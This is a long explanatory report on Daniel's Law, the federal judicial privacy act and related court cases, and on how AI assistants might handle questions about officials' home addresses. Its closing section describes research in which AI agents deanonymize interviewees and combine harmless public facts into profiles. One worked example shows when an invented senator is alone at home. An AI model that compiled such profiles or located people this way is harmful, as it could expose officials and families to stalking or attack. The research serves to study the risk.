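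A covered person, or someone the law authorizes to act for them, must first send a written notice asking the recipient to stop. The recipient then has 10 business days to comply. For about a year, a state office had to approve these requests, but the legislature dropped that step in 2023.

If the company doesn't comply, the covered person can sue. The court must award reasonable legal costs and actual damages of at least $1,000 for each violation, even if the person lost no money. It can also order the company to take the details down. Punitive damages require proof that the company willfully or recklessly disregarded the law. A separate criminal provision covers people who purposely or recklessly expose someone to harassment or harm.

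The 2023 amendments also let covered persons assign their claims to others, who can then sue. Few police officers would hire a lawyer to recover $1,000 from a website, but a company that holds thousands of claims has good reason to, so ignoring the law became much more expensive.

### What a missed deadline costs

Suppose a people-search site receives notices from 200 covered persons on Monday, June 1, 2026. The site has until Monday, June 15 to stop showing their addresses. It removes 150 in time, but a software fault leaves the other 50 online.

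The site then owes at least 50 × $1,000 = $50,000, plus legal costs, even if the fault was an honest mistake. The damages clause doesn't specify how to count violations. If the 50 entries also show unpublished telephone numbers, and a court treats each number as a second violation, the minimum doubles to $100,000. The site owes nothing for the two weeks before the deadline, or to a judge who never sent a notice, even if that judge's address is on the same page.

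About 19,000 people have assigned their claims to a single company, Atlas Data Privacy. If one website missed the deadline for all of them, the minimum award would be $19 million. Parikh's *Comment On The Third Circuit's Request To Answer Certified Questions* (2025) reports that Atlas's lawyers counted more than 150 pending cases in September 2025. At $19 million a case, the total would be about $2.9 billion. This is a rough ceiling on the minimum awards, because not every defendant will have listed every person, but it fits with Bloomberg Government's *Data Brokers Fight NJ Public Official Info Disclosure Law* (2026), which reports that the suits demand billions of dollars.

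### The federal act of 2022

Congress passed the Daniel Anderl Judicial Security and Privacy Act in December 2022 as part of a defense bill. The act protects current and retired federal judges, their spouses, parents, siblings and children, and anyone else in their households. It would therefore cover Judge Lasnik's adult children, who received pizzas at their own homes. New Jersey's law would not cover relatives in their position.

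The federal act also protects more kinds of information. Besides home addresses and personal telephone numbers, it covers license plates, the identity of children under 18, and schedules and routes for getting to school, which are part of a daily routine. The act excludes information about government employment, so a courthouse's address stays public.

The duties depend on who holds the information. Data brokers may not knowingly sell, license, trade, transfer or buy a protected person's details, even without a request. Other businesses and individuals have to act only after receiving a written request, and then have 72 hours to remove the information from the internet. Federal agencies that have posted it must also take it down on request.

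The ban on posting has three exceptions. The first covers information that is relevant to a news story, commentary or other speech on a matter of public concern, and that appears as part of it. A reporter investigating whether a judge failed to disclose the gift of a house could identify the house, but it would be harder to argue that a judge's address is relevant to a story about an unpopular ruling. The second exception covers information that the protected person has voluntarily put online since the act passed, and the third covers information that someone lawfully received from the federal government.

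Under the act, a protected person can ask a court to order removal, and anyone who knowingly disobeys the order owes damages. This makes the act slower to enforce and cheaper to break than New Jersey's law, under which a violator owes $1,000 as soon as the deadline passes. It also gives a company that made a mistake a chance to fix it before owing damages.

### Legislators and members of Congress

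The act Congress passed in 2022 protected judges but not members of Congress, and the bill from Senators Klobuchar and Cruz to cover them did not pass. In September 2025, three months after the Minnesota shootings, Senator Ron Wyden asked the Senate to give every American the right to have personal details such as home addresses removed. Cruz objected, saying Wyden's proposal could make it harder to know where sex offenders live.

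They disagreed partly about who deserves special treatment. Judges can say that they have to disappoint somebody in nearly every case and can't campaign or answer back. Legislators ask for votes, and voters have a reason to check that they live in the district, but legislators were the people Boelter attacked.

California has long let elected officials demand the removal of their home addresses from the internet. In 2016 a blogger writing as Publius protested a state database of gun owners by posting the names and home addresses of 40 state legislators who had voted for gun-control bills. The legislature's lawyers demanded that the addresses come down. In *Publius v. Boyer-Vine* (2017), a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing the law against the blogger, because he had used truthful information from public sources to make a political point.

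That ruling was preliminary and applied only to the people who had sued, but it shows why a list of legislators' homes is hard for the law to handle. The political message that made the list valuable as speech also gave readers a reason to be angry with the 40 people on it.

### Atlas's suits against data brokers

Atlas gives its subscribers the names of companies that may be publishing their details, templates for the notices, and an email service for sending them. Subscribers pay a fee and assign their claims to Atlas, which shares any damages with them. In 2024, Atlas and several police and correctional officers sued dozens of companies that allegedly ignored notices. At least two of the officers say people who stalked or threatened them found their addresses through data brokers.

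Besides people-search sites, the defendants include Zillow, Thomson Reuters and companies that sell voter data. Atlas sued several LexisNexis companies in February 2026, according to Mondaq's *NJ Privacy Law Litigation Continues In The Midst Of Uncertainty*, which also describes a pending state bill intended to reduce the number of such suits.

The companies moved 40 of the cases to federal court. Every federal trial judge in New Jersey stepped aside, so Judge Harvey Bartle of Pennsylvania took over. The companies asked him to dismiss the cases, arguing that the whole law violated the First Amendment. A reporter's earlier challenge, *Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick*, had concerned one official's address. Bartle refused in 2024, but he read the law as holding companies liable only if they were negligent. Otherwise, he reasoned, a company would have to pay even if a natural disaster had made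 it miss the deadline.

The Third Circuit wasn't sure he could do that, so in September 2025 it asked the New Jersey Supreme Court what state of mind, if any, the law required.

The companies then argued that the law made them liable even if they were not at fault, because a harsher law would be easier to strike down. Atlas argued that it had to prove negligence, which would make its cases harder to win but the law easier to uphold. The state attorney general also favored negligence. The American Civil Liberties Union of New Jersey agreed with the companies that the text did not require fault, but wanted the court to read in a fault requirement stricter than negligence.

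On August 12, 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously held that the law requires no particular state of mind for actual damages. The 2020 version of the law applied only where a "reasonable person" would expect the disclosure to expose someone to harm, but the legislature removed that wording in 2022. The court also rejected the attorney general's argument that the notice and the 10-day period amounted to a negligence rule. A careful company could still miss the deadline, for example if thousands of notices arrived at once. The court left the Third Circuit to decide whether the law is constitutional.

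A spokesperson for the attorney general's office said the office disagreed with that reading but would keep defending the law, according to New Jersey Globe's *N.J. Supreme Court says Daniel's Law imposes liability without proof of fault*. Ronald Chen, a law professor at Rutgers, thinks the ruling makes the Third Circuit more likely to strike down the law, according to Mondaq's *Managing Partner David Klein Weighs In*. His prediction has some support in the Third Circuit's own order, in which the court said the lack of a fault requirement may make parts of the law unconstitutional.

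In August, a trial judge refused to pause dozens of the suits (Baranauckas, 2026, *Data Brokers Can't Pause Judicial Privacy Law Fight*). In September, the Third Circuit refused to pause the exchange of evidence (Baranauckas, *3rd Circ. Refuses To Pause Daniel's Law Cases Amid Appeal*). The court appears not to have ruled on the constitutional question by early December 2026, so companies still have to obey the notices.

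### West Virginia's law

West Virginia passed a similar law in 2021 without the notice requirement. It banned disclosing the home address or unpublished phone number of a judge, prosecutor, public defender or police officer where a reasonable person would expect the disclosure to expose someone to harassment or harm. A company could therefore owe damages to an officer who had never contacted it.

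A retired officer brought a class action against Whitepages, Thomson Reuters, LexisNexis and other companies in 2024. Judge Michael Urbanski ruled against him in August 2025. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Strikes Down W.Va. "Doxing" Law Banning Publishing Home Addresses* (2025) excerpts the opinion. Urbanski applied strict scrutiny, the hardest test for a speech law, which requires the state to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling purpose. The law firm Troutman (2025) explains that West Virginia's law failed because companies could be made to pay without notice or any knowledge of wrongdoing.

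The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers West Virginia, upheld that decision on October 27, 2026. According to *4th Circuit Says W.Va. Daniel's Law Is Unconstitutional* (Krebs, 2026), the court said the lower court had applied "well-established" First Amendment principles. Under the usual 90-day limit, the plaintiffs have until late January 2027 to ask the US Supreme Court to take the case.

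| | New Jersey | West Virginia | Federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In force, under challenge | Struck down | In force |
| Notice needed first | Yes | No | Yes, except for data brokers |
| Time to comply | 10 business days | None | 72 hours |
| Written exception for news | No | No | Yes |
| Fault needed for basic damages | No | No, according to the trial court | Knowingly disobeying a court order |

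The Fourth Circuit's decision doesn't bind the Third Circuit. The Fourth Circuit also described West Virginia's law as unlike those of other states, which helps New Jersey. But New Jersey's law has two of the same problems as West Virginia's: it has no fault requirement and no exception for news. Clark Hill, a law firm that Smalley quotes, thinks the decision could influence the New Jersey case and threaten similar laws elsewhere.

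### The free-speech arguments

The companies accept that protecting judges and police officers is a compelling purpose. They argue that Daniel's Law restricts too much speech and does so based on content, since a company can publish a house's price but not the name of the judge who lives there. FIRE, a free-speech group, objects in *Atlas Data Privacy Corp. v. We Inform, LLC* that officials can stop a website from publishing an address that is still in public records. If anyone can read the deed at the county office, the ban protects the judge only from people who wouldn't look it up there.

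This repeats the "already public" argument as a constitutional claim. It is stronger against the government than against an AI company, because a state looks inconsistent when it keeps an address in its own records but punishes others for repeating it. In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), the US Supreme Court protected a newspaper that had printed a rape victim's name after the police put it in a report available to reporters. The Court was also troubled that the newspaper was liable regardless of fault.

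Press groups worry about stories in which the address itself is newsworthy. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press argued in *Jackson v. Thomson Reuters America Corporation* (2026) that West Virginia's law could stop journalists from publishing an address even when it was central to holding an official to account. An example would be a police chief who receives a residency allowance from a city but lives outside it.

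Companies may also remove too much. A website that receives thousands of notices has 10 business days to comply and risks $1,000 for each entry, so it might delete everyone with a similar name. The Third Circuit took this worry seriously but added that a home address is a clear, objective category, so a company should usually know what it has to remove.

The New Jersey Attorney General's brief in *Atlas Data Privacy v. We Inform* (2025) defends the law, arguing that laws protecting privacy at home have long existed alongside the First Amendment, and that most of the speech at issue is commercial, which the Constitution protects less. A broker that sells a profile contributes little to debate about the judge. The brief also calls the law content-neutral. That claim is harder to accept, and Bartle rejected it even though he upheld the law. The privacy group EPIC (2025) urged the Third Circuit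 not to treat every data-protection law as unconstitutional censorship.

The West Virginia plaintiff went further and argued that publishing the addresses was "integral" to criminal conduct (Foretek, 2026, *Ex-Law Officer Urges 4th Circ. To Uphold W.Va. Privacy Law*). That might be true of someone who sends a judge's address to an armed man, but not of a website that lists millions of people, nearly all of whom will never be attacked.

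New Jersey has the stronger argument on notice, because a company that has received a removal notice knows exactly whose details it must remove. It has the weaker one on fault, but the legislature could fix much of that weakness by excusing companies that took reasonable care. Companies that ignore the notices would still be liable.

### Whether an AI assistant's answer is a disclosure

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether Daniel's Law or the federal act applies to an AI assistant's answer, though the wording of each law gives some indication of how one might rule.

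New Jersey's wording easily covers AI assistants. An assistant that reads a judge's address on a people-search page and repeats it to a user has disclosed it, because the law's definition of disclosing includes giving. This is true even if only one person sees the answer. It is also true if the people-search site disclosed the address first, since the law also forbids redisclosing. An agent that worked out the address from old deeds and relatives' profiles and gave it to a user would be disclosing it too, even though no single source had published it as the judge's home.

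The federal act mainly prohibits posting information publicly on the internet. Grok's reply about Portnoy's house was public in that sense because anyone could read the thread, but a private chat may not be. However, the act also bars anyone who has received a request from transferring the information to another person by any medium, and a court could read that as covering a private chat.

An address that a model has memorized is harder to classify. Atlas could argue that a model able to produce an address makes it available before anybody asks, like an entry in a database that nobody has searched. A developer could reply that a model has no entries to look up, and that it may give the right address once and a wrong one the next time. This reply is somewhat persuasive, because the models that Subramani and colleagues tested seldom reproduced personal details exactly. But it no longer matters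 once the model gives the address to a user.

Disclosing a wrong address probably isn't a violation, because the address isn't the covered person's home. The family living there would have no claim unless one of them was covered and had sent a notice.

Developers might also rely on Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for content that others provide. It would help most when an assistant only links to someone else's page. It is unsettled whether the law covers an answer the model wrote itself, and the case for protection is weaker when the model has combined several sources to reach a conclusion that none of them contains.

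### Whether a notice binds the developer

Daniel's Law applies to any "person, business, or association" that receives a notice. It has no exemption for AI developers and is not limited to data brokers. Atlas seems to read the law the same way, given the range of defendants it has sued, but the courts have not yet decided whether those defendants broke the law.

A developer based in California may still be subject to courts in New Jersey. In March 2026 a federal judge found that seven of the eight data companies that contested the court's authority over them had deliberately done business in New Jersey, according to Law360's *Atlas Data Privacy Corporation v. PublicNSA, LLC et al*. A developer with paying users in the state would be in a similar position.

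An AI developer is less clearly a data broker, which matters because the federal act gives brokers duties even without a request. The act's definition covers companies that gather personal information about people who aren't their customers in order to sell it or otherwise profit from giving others access. A chatbot company may not fit, because it profits from subscriptions and addresses are a tiny part of what it provides. The act applies more clearly to the company that sold it the data. A broker that knowingly sells an AI developer a file containing a federal judge's address violates the act.

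New Jersey adopted its own definition of a data broker in June 2026, in a law that requires brokers to register with the state. National Law Review's *New Jersey Bans Sale of Sensitive Data and Creates Public Registry* quotes the definition as covering those who knowingly collect or buy personal data about people with whom they have no direct relationship, and then sell or license it. An ordinary chatbot answer doesn't look much like a sale of data. The law also bans nearly everyone from selling "precise geolocation data", with a penalty of $50,000 per record, so it might apply to a service that sold someone's live location. It doesn't list home addresses as sensitive.

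A judge may also send a notice to the wrong company. Many businesses build assistants on another developer's model. If one of them connects the model to a people-search site, a judge who has written only to the developer has not notified the business that provides the address, and would have to find and write to that business too.

### Honoring a notice without keeping a list of homes

A company has to know whom a removal notice concerns, and usually which address, to act on it. A company that keeps every notice therefore accumulates a list of confirmed current home addresses of judges and police officers. If stolen, that list would be more dangerous than the scattered and partly outdated entries the notices were meant to remove.

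The simplest solution is for an assistant not to give out any named person's home address without a good reason. It then doesn't need a list of protected people, because it treats judges the same whether or not they have sent a notice. The developer can record that it received a notice and delete the address. This policy goes well beyond what the law requires, and the companies say the law will push everyone into doing that. But the First Amendment restricts governments, and a private developer is free to decide that its product won't look up home addresses.

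A developer that wants its assistant to answer most address questions needs a way to recognize protected addresses. It could keep a list of names only, which would reveal less than a list of addresses. But many people share a name, so blocking questions about a police officer called John Smith would also block questions about every other John Smith.

The developer could instead store each address as a hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the address and can't easily turn back into it. Before showing an answer, the system would hash any address in it and look for a match. Ordinary hashing wouldn't be safe, because New Jersey has fewer than four million homes, and anyone who stole the list could hash every address in the state within seconds and find the matches. A keyed hash prevents this by mixing in a secret number, called a key, which the developer stores separately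 so that a thief would need both the list and the key.

Even a secret list can leak through refusals. If an assistant gives out the addresses of ordinary people but refuses for covered persons, a user who has found three possible addresses for a judge could ask who lives at each. A refusal for only the second would point to the judge's house. Refusing all three questions reveals nothing, which is another reason to treat everyone alike.

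Retraining a model to forget an address within 10 business days is unrealistic, so a developer would need to check answers before users see them. Those checks don't help once people run a downloaded model on their own computers. The developer can release a corrected version, but users don't have to install it.

### Laws in Germany, the Netherlands and Britain

Some European countries punish people who spread an address to endanger or frighten someone, which avoids much of the argument over data brokers. Germany made this a crime in September 2021, after far-right groups had circulated lists of their opponents. Section 126a of its criminal code covers anyone who publicly spreads personal data in a way that could expose a person to certain serious offenses, if the circumstances show that this was the aim. Spreading one person's address is enough, although people call the law a ban on enemy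 lists. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the information was not generally accessible, so the ban also covers addresses that were already public.

Germany also controls one of the main sources of home addresses, the register in which residents have to record where they live. Anyone who can identify a particular person can normally get that person's current address from the register for a fee. Someone in danger can ask for a block, and the authorities have to consider whether the person's job or volunteer work exposes them to hostility, a rule that helps local politicians. A block stops the register from giving out the address but doesn't remove copies held elsewhere.

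The Dutch offense, in force since January 2024, covers obtaining someone's personal data, as well as passing it on, in order to frighten them, cause them serious nuisance or seriously hinder their work. A person who asked an assistant for a judge's address for one of those purposes could commit the offense by receiving it, even without telling anyone else. The maximum sentence is higher when the victim is, for example, a politician, judge or journalist. The assistant's developer would ordinarily have none of these purposes, so the user would be the one committing the offense, and the user's messages might be the best evidence of intent.

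In Britain, people standing for Parliament can keep their home address off the published list of candidates and the ballot paper, which then show only the constituency where they live. Voters can still see whether a candidate is local. Candidates who act as their own election agents may still have to publish their home address, a gap the government said in 2025 it would close.

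## A New Jersey reporter and the police director's address

In March 2023 Charles Kratovil, editor of the local news site New Brunswick Today, asked whether the police director of New Brunswick, New Jersey, still lived in the city. The director, Anthony Caputo, was a retired police officer, so Daniel's Law covered him. His deputy replied that the law protected an officer's place of residence. Kratovil later learned from a voting record that Caputo had a home in Cape May, about two hours' drive away. He sued for the right to publish the street address as well as the town. He lost in three courts, but all three agreed that he could name the town.

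### From a voter record to a lawsuit

Caputo also sat on the board of the city's Parking Authority. When the city council gave him a five-year term there, New Brunswick Today (2019) reported that he was the only department head who consistently missed the council's meetings. InsiderNJ's *In Kratovil Case, Daniel's Law Protects Public Official from Scrutiny* places his home 140 miles from the city and argues that this was clearly newsworthy.

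The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *Charles Kratovil v. City of New Brunswick* (2025) recounts how Kratovil got the address. He asked Cape May County's election board for Caputo's voter profile. The election board blacked out the address on the first copy, but Kratovil could still see that Caputo had registered in the county, and he showed that copy to the Parking Authority's board. He then told the records officer that Caputo had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the address. In April the officer sent him a second copy with the address visible. The city later called this a mistake.

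At a council meeting on May 3, Kratovil named the street but not the house number, and gave council members copies of the full record. He received Caputo's written notice under Daniel's Law on May 15. The law restricts only people who have received a notice, so he had not broken it at the meeting. Nobody sued or prosecuted him, but in July he asked a court to rule that the law was unconstitutional as applied to the article he was planning.

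The deputy's reply in March overstated the law. The Supreme Court of New Jersey later held that "address" in Daniel's Law means a full street address usable for mail, and that the name of a town doesn't count. The police department had used a safety law to avoid a fair question about whether its director lived near his job. An assistant that refused to say which town a police director lives in would make the same mistake.

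It is less clear whether Kratovil could have kept naming the street without the number. A letter needs both, so the court's definition suggests that he could. But on a street with only six houses, the name alone nearly reveals the address.

### The precedents on truthful publication

Kratovil relied on several US Supreme Court decisions about the press. In *Cox Broadcasting v. Cohn* (1975), the Court protected a broadcaster that had named a murdered rape victim after a reporter found her name in court records. In *Smith v. Daily Mail* (1979), two West Virginia newspapers had named a juvenile accused in a shooting. They learned of the shooting from police radio and got the name from witnesses and officials. State law made it a crime for a newspaper to print an accused juvenile's name without a judge's permission.

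The Court ruled for the newspapers. It held that a state may not punish a newspaper for publishing truthful, lawfully obtained information about a matter of public significance, unless the punishment is needed to further "a state interest of the highest order". The West Virginia law failed partly because it applied only to newspapers, and radio stations had already broadcast the name.

*Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), which concerned a rape victim's name in a police report, added that any punishment must be narrowly tailored to that interest. The Court reasoned that a government can usually protect a secret by not releasing it, and that punishing people for repeating public facts rarely achieves much. It also worried that reporters would have to check every official release for details they might not be allowed to print. But it refused to hold that the Constitution always protects publishing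 the truth.

Kratovil argued that his case met this test. The address was correct, an election office had given it to him, and it was relevant to a story about an absent official. He accepted that protecting officials from attack was an interest of the highest order. The courts therefore had to decide whether the street address was a matter of public concern and whether Daniel's Law was narrow enough.

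Matthew Platkin (2025), then New Jersey's attorney general, gave the state's reply in *Amended Brief of Amicus Curiae Matthew J. Platkin*. He argued that voters might want a new police director if they learned that theirs lived in Cape May, but that learning the street would not change anyone's mind. He also warned that Kratovil's argument could extend constitutional protection to every detail with some connection to a newsworthy subject. A reporter could then publish which room was Caputo's bedroom, because he slept there, or when his children came home from school, because they lived there too.

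Platkin also thought it would be perverse for a family to permanently lose its protection because of one records officer's mistake. This is a good answer to the argument that Kratovil obtained the address lawfully, though it is stronger when an address was released once by mistake than when anyone can find it in state records.

### Why Kratovil lost

The trial judge and the appeals court both held that Caputo's town was a matter of public concern but his street was not. In *Charles Kratovil vs. City of New Brunswick, et al* (2024), the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court called this a "commonsense resolution". Press groups, including the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, had argued that the trial court's ruling interfered with decisions that belong to editors.

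The Appellate Division answered that the trial judge hadn't told Kratovil what to publish and had only declined to shield him from penalties in advance. That answer is rather weak, because the editor of a small news site who faces at least $1,000 in damages, legal costs and possibly a criminal charge will probably treat the ruling as an instruction.

The state's highest court ruled against Kratovil on June 17, 2025, three days after the shootings of the Minnesota lawmakers. All five judges who took part agreed on the outcome, but they rejected the lower courts' main reason for it.

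The judges held that the street address related to a matter of public concern, because the test applies to the subject of an article and not to each detail separately. In *Florida Star* the matter of public concern was the crime, and publishing the victim's name was protected as part of a report about it. The judges also cited a federal appeals court's warning that too much judicial editing "would blunt the quills of even the most honorable journalists".

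Kratovil lost because the court found Daniel's Law narrow enough, since it covers a short list of officials, protects a short list of facts, and requires notice. Unlike the laws in *Daily Mail* and *Florida Star*, it also applies equally to newspapers and to people who spread information by word of mouth.

The reporter had suggested three ways to narrow the law. The state could train its records officers and make them liable for careless releases, add the exception for news that Congress put in the federal act, or drop the criminal penalties. The court saw no evidence that more training would have prevented the mistake, and thought criminal penalties were needed as a deterrent. It rejected the news exception because the legislature had decided that disclosure was dangerous no matter who made it.

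The court was least convincing on the news exception. Federal judges face the same danger as state judges, yet Congress included an exception for reporters whose stories depend on an address. A similar exception in New Jersey might not have helped Kratovil, since his story didn't need the street name, but it would help reporters who do need to publish an address.

The ACLU of New Jersey, which represented Kratovil, responded that it respected the law's purpose but that the right to free speech limited the law. The case appears to have gone no further as of December 2026. Caputo retired at the start of 2024, before the first appeal was decided. The ruling covers only Kratovil's situation, and the federal court hearing the data brokers' challenge doesn't have to follow a state court's reading of the First Amendment.

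### The blogger who won in California

The blogger known as Publius won in court with a much more dangerous list. In 2016 he posted the home addresses of 40 California legislators to protest a state database that recorded the home addresses of people who bought ammunition. He called his list a "tyrant registry". The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Memorandum Decision and Order re Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2017) describes how he took the legislators' addresses and phone numbers from a free people-search site and told readers that the information was already public and "just now in one convenient location".

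Within days, at least four state senators reported that they or a relative had received a call at home from a man who said he knew their address. One call reached a senator's stepson, who was alone in the house. At least two other senators received threatening messages online. WordPress, which hosted the blog, took down the whole post immediately after the legislature's lawyers wrote to it. When someone copied the list to a gun forum in New England, the lawyers sent its owner a similar demand, and he complied.

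Judge Lawrence O'Neill accepted that the addresses might not matter to the public on their own. But Publius was protesting a government list of people's homes by making his own, so the addresses were his message. O'Neill compared him to a Virginia woman who had posted other people's Social Security numbers online to show that the state was publishing them in its land records. A federal appeals court had also protected her, even though she could have blacked out the numbers.

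O'Neill then found several faults in the California law. An official only had to describe a threat or a fear, and nobody checked whether the fear was reasonable. The law also made no distinction between revealing a secret and repeating a public record. It applied only to addresses posted online, so a newspaper could publish the same list on paper.

| | Kratovil | Publius |
|---|---|---|
| Information | One official's street address | 40 legislators' home addresses and phone numbers |
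| Reason for publishing it | To show that an official lived far away | To protest a government list by copying its form |
| Could he make the point without it? | Yes, by naming the town | Only with a much weaker protest |
| Threats described in the ruling | None | Calls or messages involving at least six senators |
| What the law required of the official | A written request | A written request describing a threat or fear |
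| What triggered the law | Disclosure by any means after notice | Posting online |
| Outcome | Final loss | Preliminary order in his favor |

These differences don't fully explain the results, and Kratovil might have won before O'Neill. New Jersey's law requires less of an official than California's did, because a judge or police officer doesn't have to claim to be afraid, but the New Jersey court didn't count this against the law. The courts also disagreed about addresses that come from public records. O'Neill thought the state had weakened its case by releasing them, while the New Jersey judges treated the release as one clerk's apparent error.

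The rulings are a poor guide to what an assistant should do, because neither court compared risks. The Constitution protected Publius from the state of California, but it didn't require WordPress to host his list or any other company to help him make one. An assistant could help him write the protest, explain the ammunition database and find each legislator's vote and office telephone number. It should refuse to collect the 40 home addresses. Refusing would weaken his protest, but the addresses also let strangers call senators at home.

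### When an official's residence matters

New Jersey requires many public employees to live in the state. It defines a "principal residence" as the person's legal address for voting, the place most clearly the center of their domestic life, and where they spend most of their time outside work. In January 2025 the Asbury Park Press' *NJ watchdog chief owns house in Maryland, teaches in D.C* (2025) applied that definition to the head of the state's investigations commission. She owned a house in Maryland, taught in Washington and voted in Tinton Falls, New Jersey. State records showed no request for an exemption. Readers could see why her residence was in question without knowing the street number of either home.

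Rahm Emanuel's 2011 campaign for mayor of Chicago shows what kind of evidence can settle such a dispute. Candidates had to have lived in the city for the year before the election, but Emanuel had spent most of that time in Washington as President Obama's chief of staff and had rented out his Chicago house. Both sides knew where the house was, but that didn't settle whether he was still a resident. An appeals court took him off the ballot, and three days later the Illinois Supreme Court put him back on. It held that he had never given up his residence, because he had always meant to return. He had left belongings in the house, and he still voted from there and paid the property tax.

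Caputo said he had rented places near his work and stayed in them on weekdays, and on weekends when his duties required it. Publishing the Cape May address couldn't show whether that was true. Leases or utility bills for the rented places might have, and attendance records from the boards he served on would have been better evidence of whether he was neglecting his job.

A story about where a politician lives often needs to name only the state or town. Platkin cited coverage of Eric Adams, who had a home in Fort Lee, New Jersey, when he ran for mayor of New York, and David McCormick, who had one in Connecticut when he ran for the Senate in Pennsylvania. Both men won after voters had heard about their second homes.

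### Protest outside an official's home

Some people want an official's street address so that they can protest outside. In *Frisby v. Schultz* (1988), the US Supreme Court upheld a ban on residential picketing in Brookfield, Wisconsin, where opponents of abortion had repeatedly picketed a doctor's house. The Court read the ban as applying only to protests aimed at a particular home, so a group could still march through the neighborhood. In a town with such a ban, protesters need a house number only for the kind of protest that is illegal. Federal law also forbids picketing a judge's home to influence a ruling. But many places have no such ban, and two decisions that O'Neill relied on treated organizing lawful pickets as a legitimate reason to publish police officers' addresses. An assistant that withholds an address in those places makes a lawful protest harder, and only the danger to the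 people in the house can justify that. It can still explain the local rules and say where the official will next appear in public.

### Answering with the town

The outcome of Kratovil's case suggests that an assistant can discuss where someone lives without giving the address. If a user had asked in 2023 whether New Brunswick's police director lived in the city, an assistant could have replied that he had registered to vote in Cape May, about two hours away. The first copy of the voter profile, with the address blacked out, supported nearly all of that answer.

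Knowing the town isn't enough when an official has to live in a particular district of a large city. The assistant can then compare the address with the district map and report only whether it is in the district, so the user doesn't need to see the address.

The assistant should also say what record it relied on and how old the record is. Voter registration shows where someone claims legal residence, but the person may actually live somewhere else. A people-search profile may be out of date or belong to someone with the same name, and many of Grok's answers to Futurism had these problems. Wrongly telling voters that a council member lives outside the district could make that person lose an election, so the assistant shouldn't state it as fact based on one listing.

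An assistant that leaves out the street can still reveal it through a link. Assistants with web search usually cite the pages they used, and one of those pages may be an unredacted voter profile. The assistant can instead name the office that holds the record, so that a user can check the claim without being taken straight to the house number.

### When the town is not enough

Cape May has fewer than 3,000 year-round residents, so a stranger who learns that an official lives there has few homes to search. The stranger also knows which county's property and voting records to check. Kratovil knew which election board to ask because he suspected the director lived in Cape May. When an official faces active threats, an assistant might do better to say only that the official lives outside the city, if that answers the user's question.

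Yes-or-no answers can reveal too much if the user keeps asking. A user could ask whether the official lives north of the river, then east of the station, and so on. If each answer rules out half the remaining homes, 14 questions could single out one home among about 16,000 (2¹⁴ = 16,384). Exact distances from three landmarks would identify the home with fewer questions. An assistant can avoid most of this by answering only about boundaries that a residency rule uses and by rounding distances, for instance to the nearest half hour of driving.

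Cases are harder when the property itself is part of the story. Platkin conceded that the state's argument might fail if a judge had bought a house cheaply from someone with a case before the court. To assess the accusation, readers would need to know what the house had sold for before, what its neighborhood was like and whether it looked worth more than the judge paid. A reporter could print most of that without the house number. But Platkin acknowledges in a footnote to his brief that readers might be able to find the address from a photograph, using image-search tools such as Google Lens.

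A reporter may also have to visit the house. In 2022 The New Yorker reported that Mark Meadows, President Trump's former chief of staff, had registered to vote from a mobile home in North Carolina. The home's former owner said Meadows had never spent a night there. The reporter needed more than the name of the town to find that owner. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Meadows, partly because of a lease and phone records that placed his wife in the area.

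Reporters need more detail to check a story than readers need to understand it. If a reporter uploads the deed, an assistant can compare the price with nearby sales or work out which district the house is in, because the reporter already knows the address. If the reporter doesn't have the deed, the assistant can explain which county office keeps it and how to ask for a copy.

That takes time. Kratovil received the full voter profile about a month after the police department declined to answer his question. Most stories about where an official lives can wait that long, but a voter who becomes suspicious of a candidate a week before the election needs an answer sooner.

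## Experiments with AI agents that identify people and build profiles

Charles Kratovil wanted one fact about one official, and a single record contained it. An AI agent can also combine facts from several sources to work out something no single record contains, such as which evenings an official spends at home alone. In 2025 and 2026, researchers ran several experiments on how well agents combine scattered facts about people. In most of these experiments, the agent has to name an anonymous person, whereas someone looking for a senator already knows the name. Both tasks require the agent to find facts on different pages and check that they concern the same person.

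### How harmless facts add up

Consider an invented state senator, Laura Brandt. Five things about her family are public.

| Fact | Who published it, and why |
|---|---|
| She and her husband own a particular house | The county, so that buyers and lenders can check ownership |
| He is a nurse who works on Thursday nights | A hospital newsletter, to thank the night team |
| Their daughter swims on Thursdays from six to eight | The swimming club, to tell parents when to come |
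| The senate doesn't sit on Thursday evenings | The legislature, to inform the public |
| She reads bills at her kitchen table on Thursdays | Brandt herself, in a friendly interview |

A neighbor might know all five facts, and no publisher acted unreasonably. Together, they show that Brandt is alone in a known house every Thursday between six and eight.

A lookup would only repeat a published fact, but this is an example of the mosaic effect, in which facts that are harmless separately become sensitive when combined. Nobody considered whether the combined result was safe. Brandt could ask websites to remove her address, but the swimming club's timetable doesn't mention her, and other parents need it. An assistant that judged each of the five questions separately might answer them all.

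The more facts a profile contains, the more likely it is to include an error. If an agent has a 90% chance of being right about each of five facts, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. At 98% per fact, that chance rises to about 90%, so a modest gain on single facts makes a profile much more reliable. In practice, mistakes tend to occur together, because an agent that confuses two women named Laura Brandt will get most of the facts wrong at once. An error also may not stop a stalker, who can return the next Thursday after finding the whole family at home.

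A patient person could identify people and build these profiles by hand. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* argues that models mostly use clues a skilled investigator would also notice, and that they weaken privacy by making the investigation take little effort.

### Putting names to anonymous interviews

*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) is the most detailed test of such agents. Wen and Li started with 822 real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own identities and linked to web pages about themselves. A model extracted facts from those pages and wrote an invented interview with each person about using AI at work. Wen and Li then removed names and other direct identifiers. Because they knew whom each interview was based on, they could check every answer the agents gave, which is rarely possible with real anonymous interviews. Thirty people who tried to tell some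 of the invented interviews from real ones were right 49.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

The researchers then told agents to identify the interviewees. They tested 15 combinations of model, search settings and reasoning settings. Agents with search could make up to ten searches per interview, and the researchers filtered out results from the Reddit forum where they had found the interviewees. The five best combinations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews. The fastest of the five took 41 seconds on average, and the slowest took 258.

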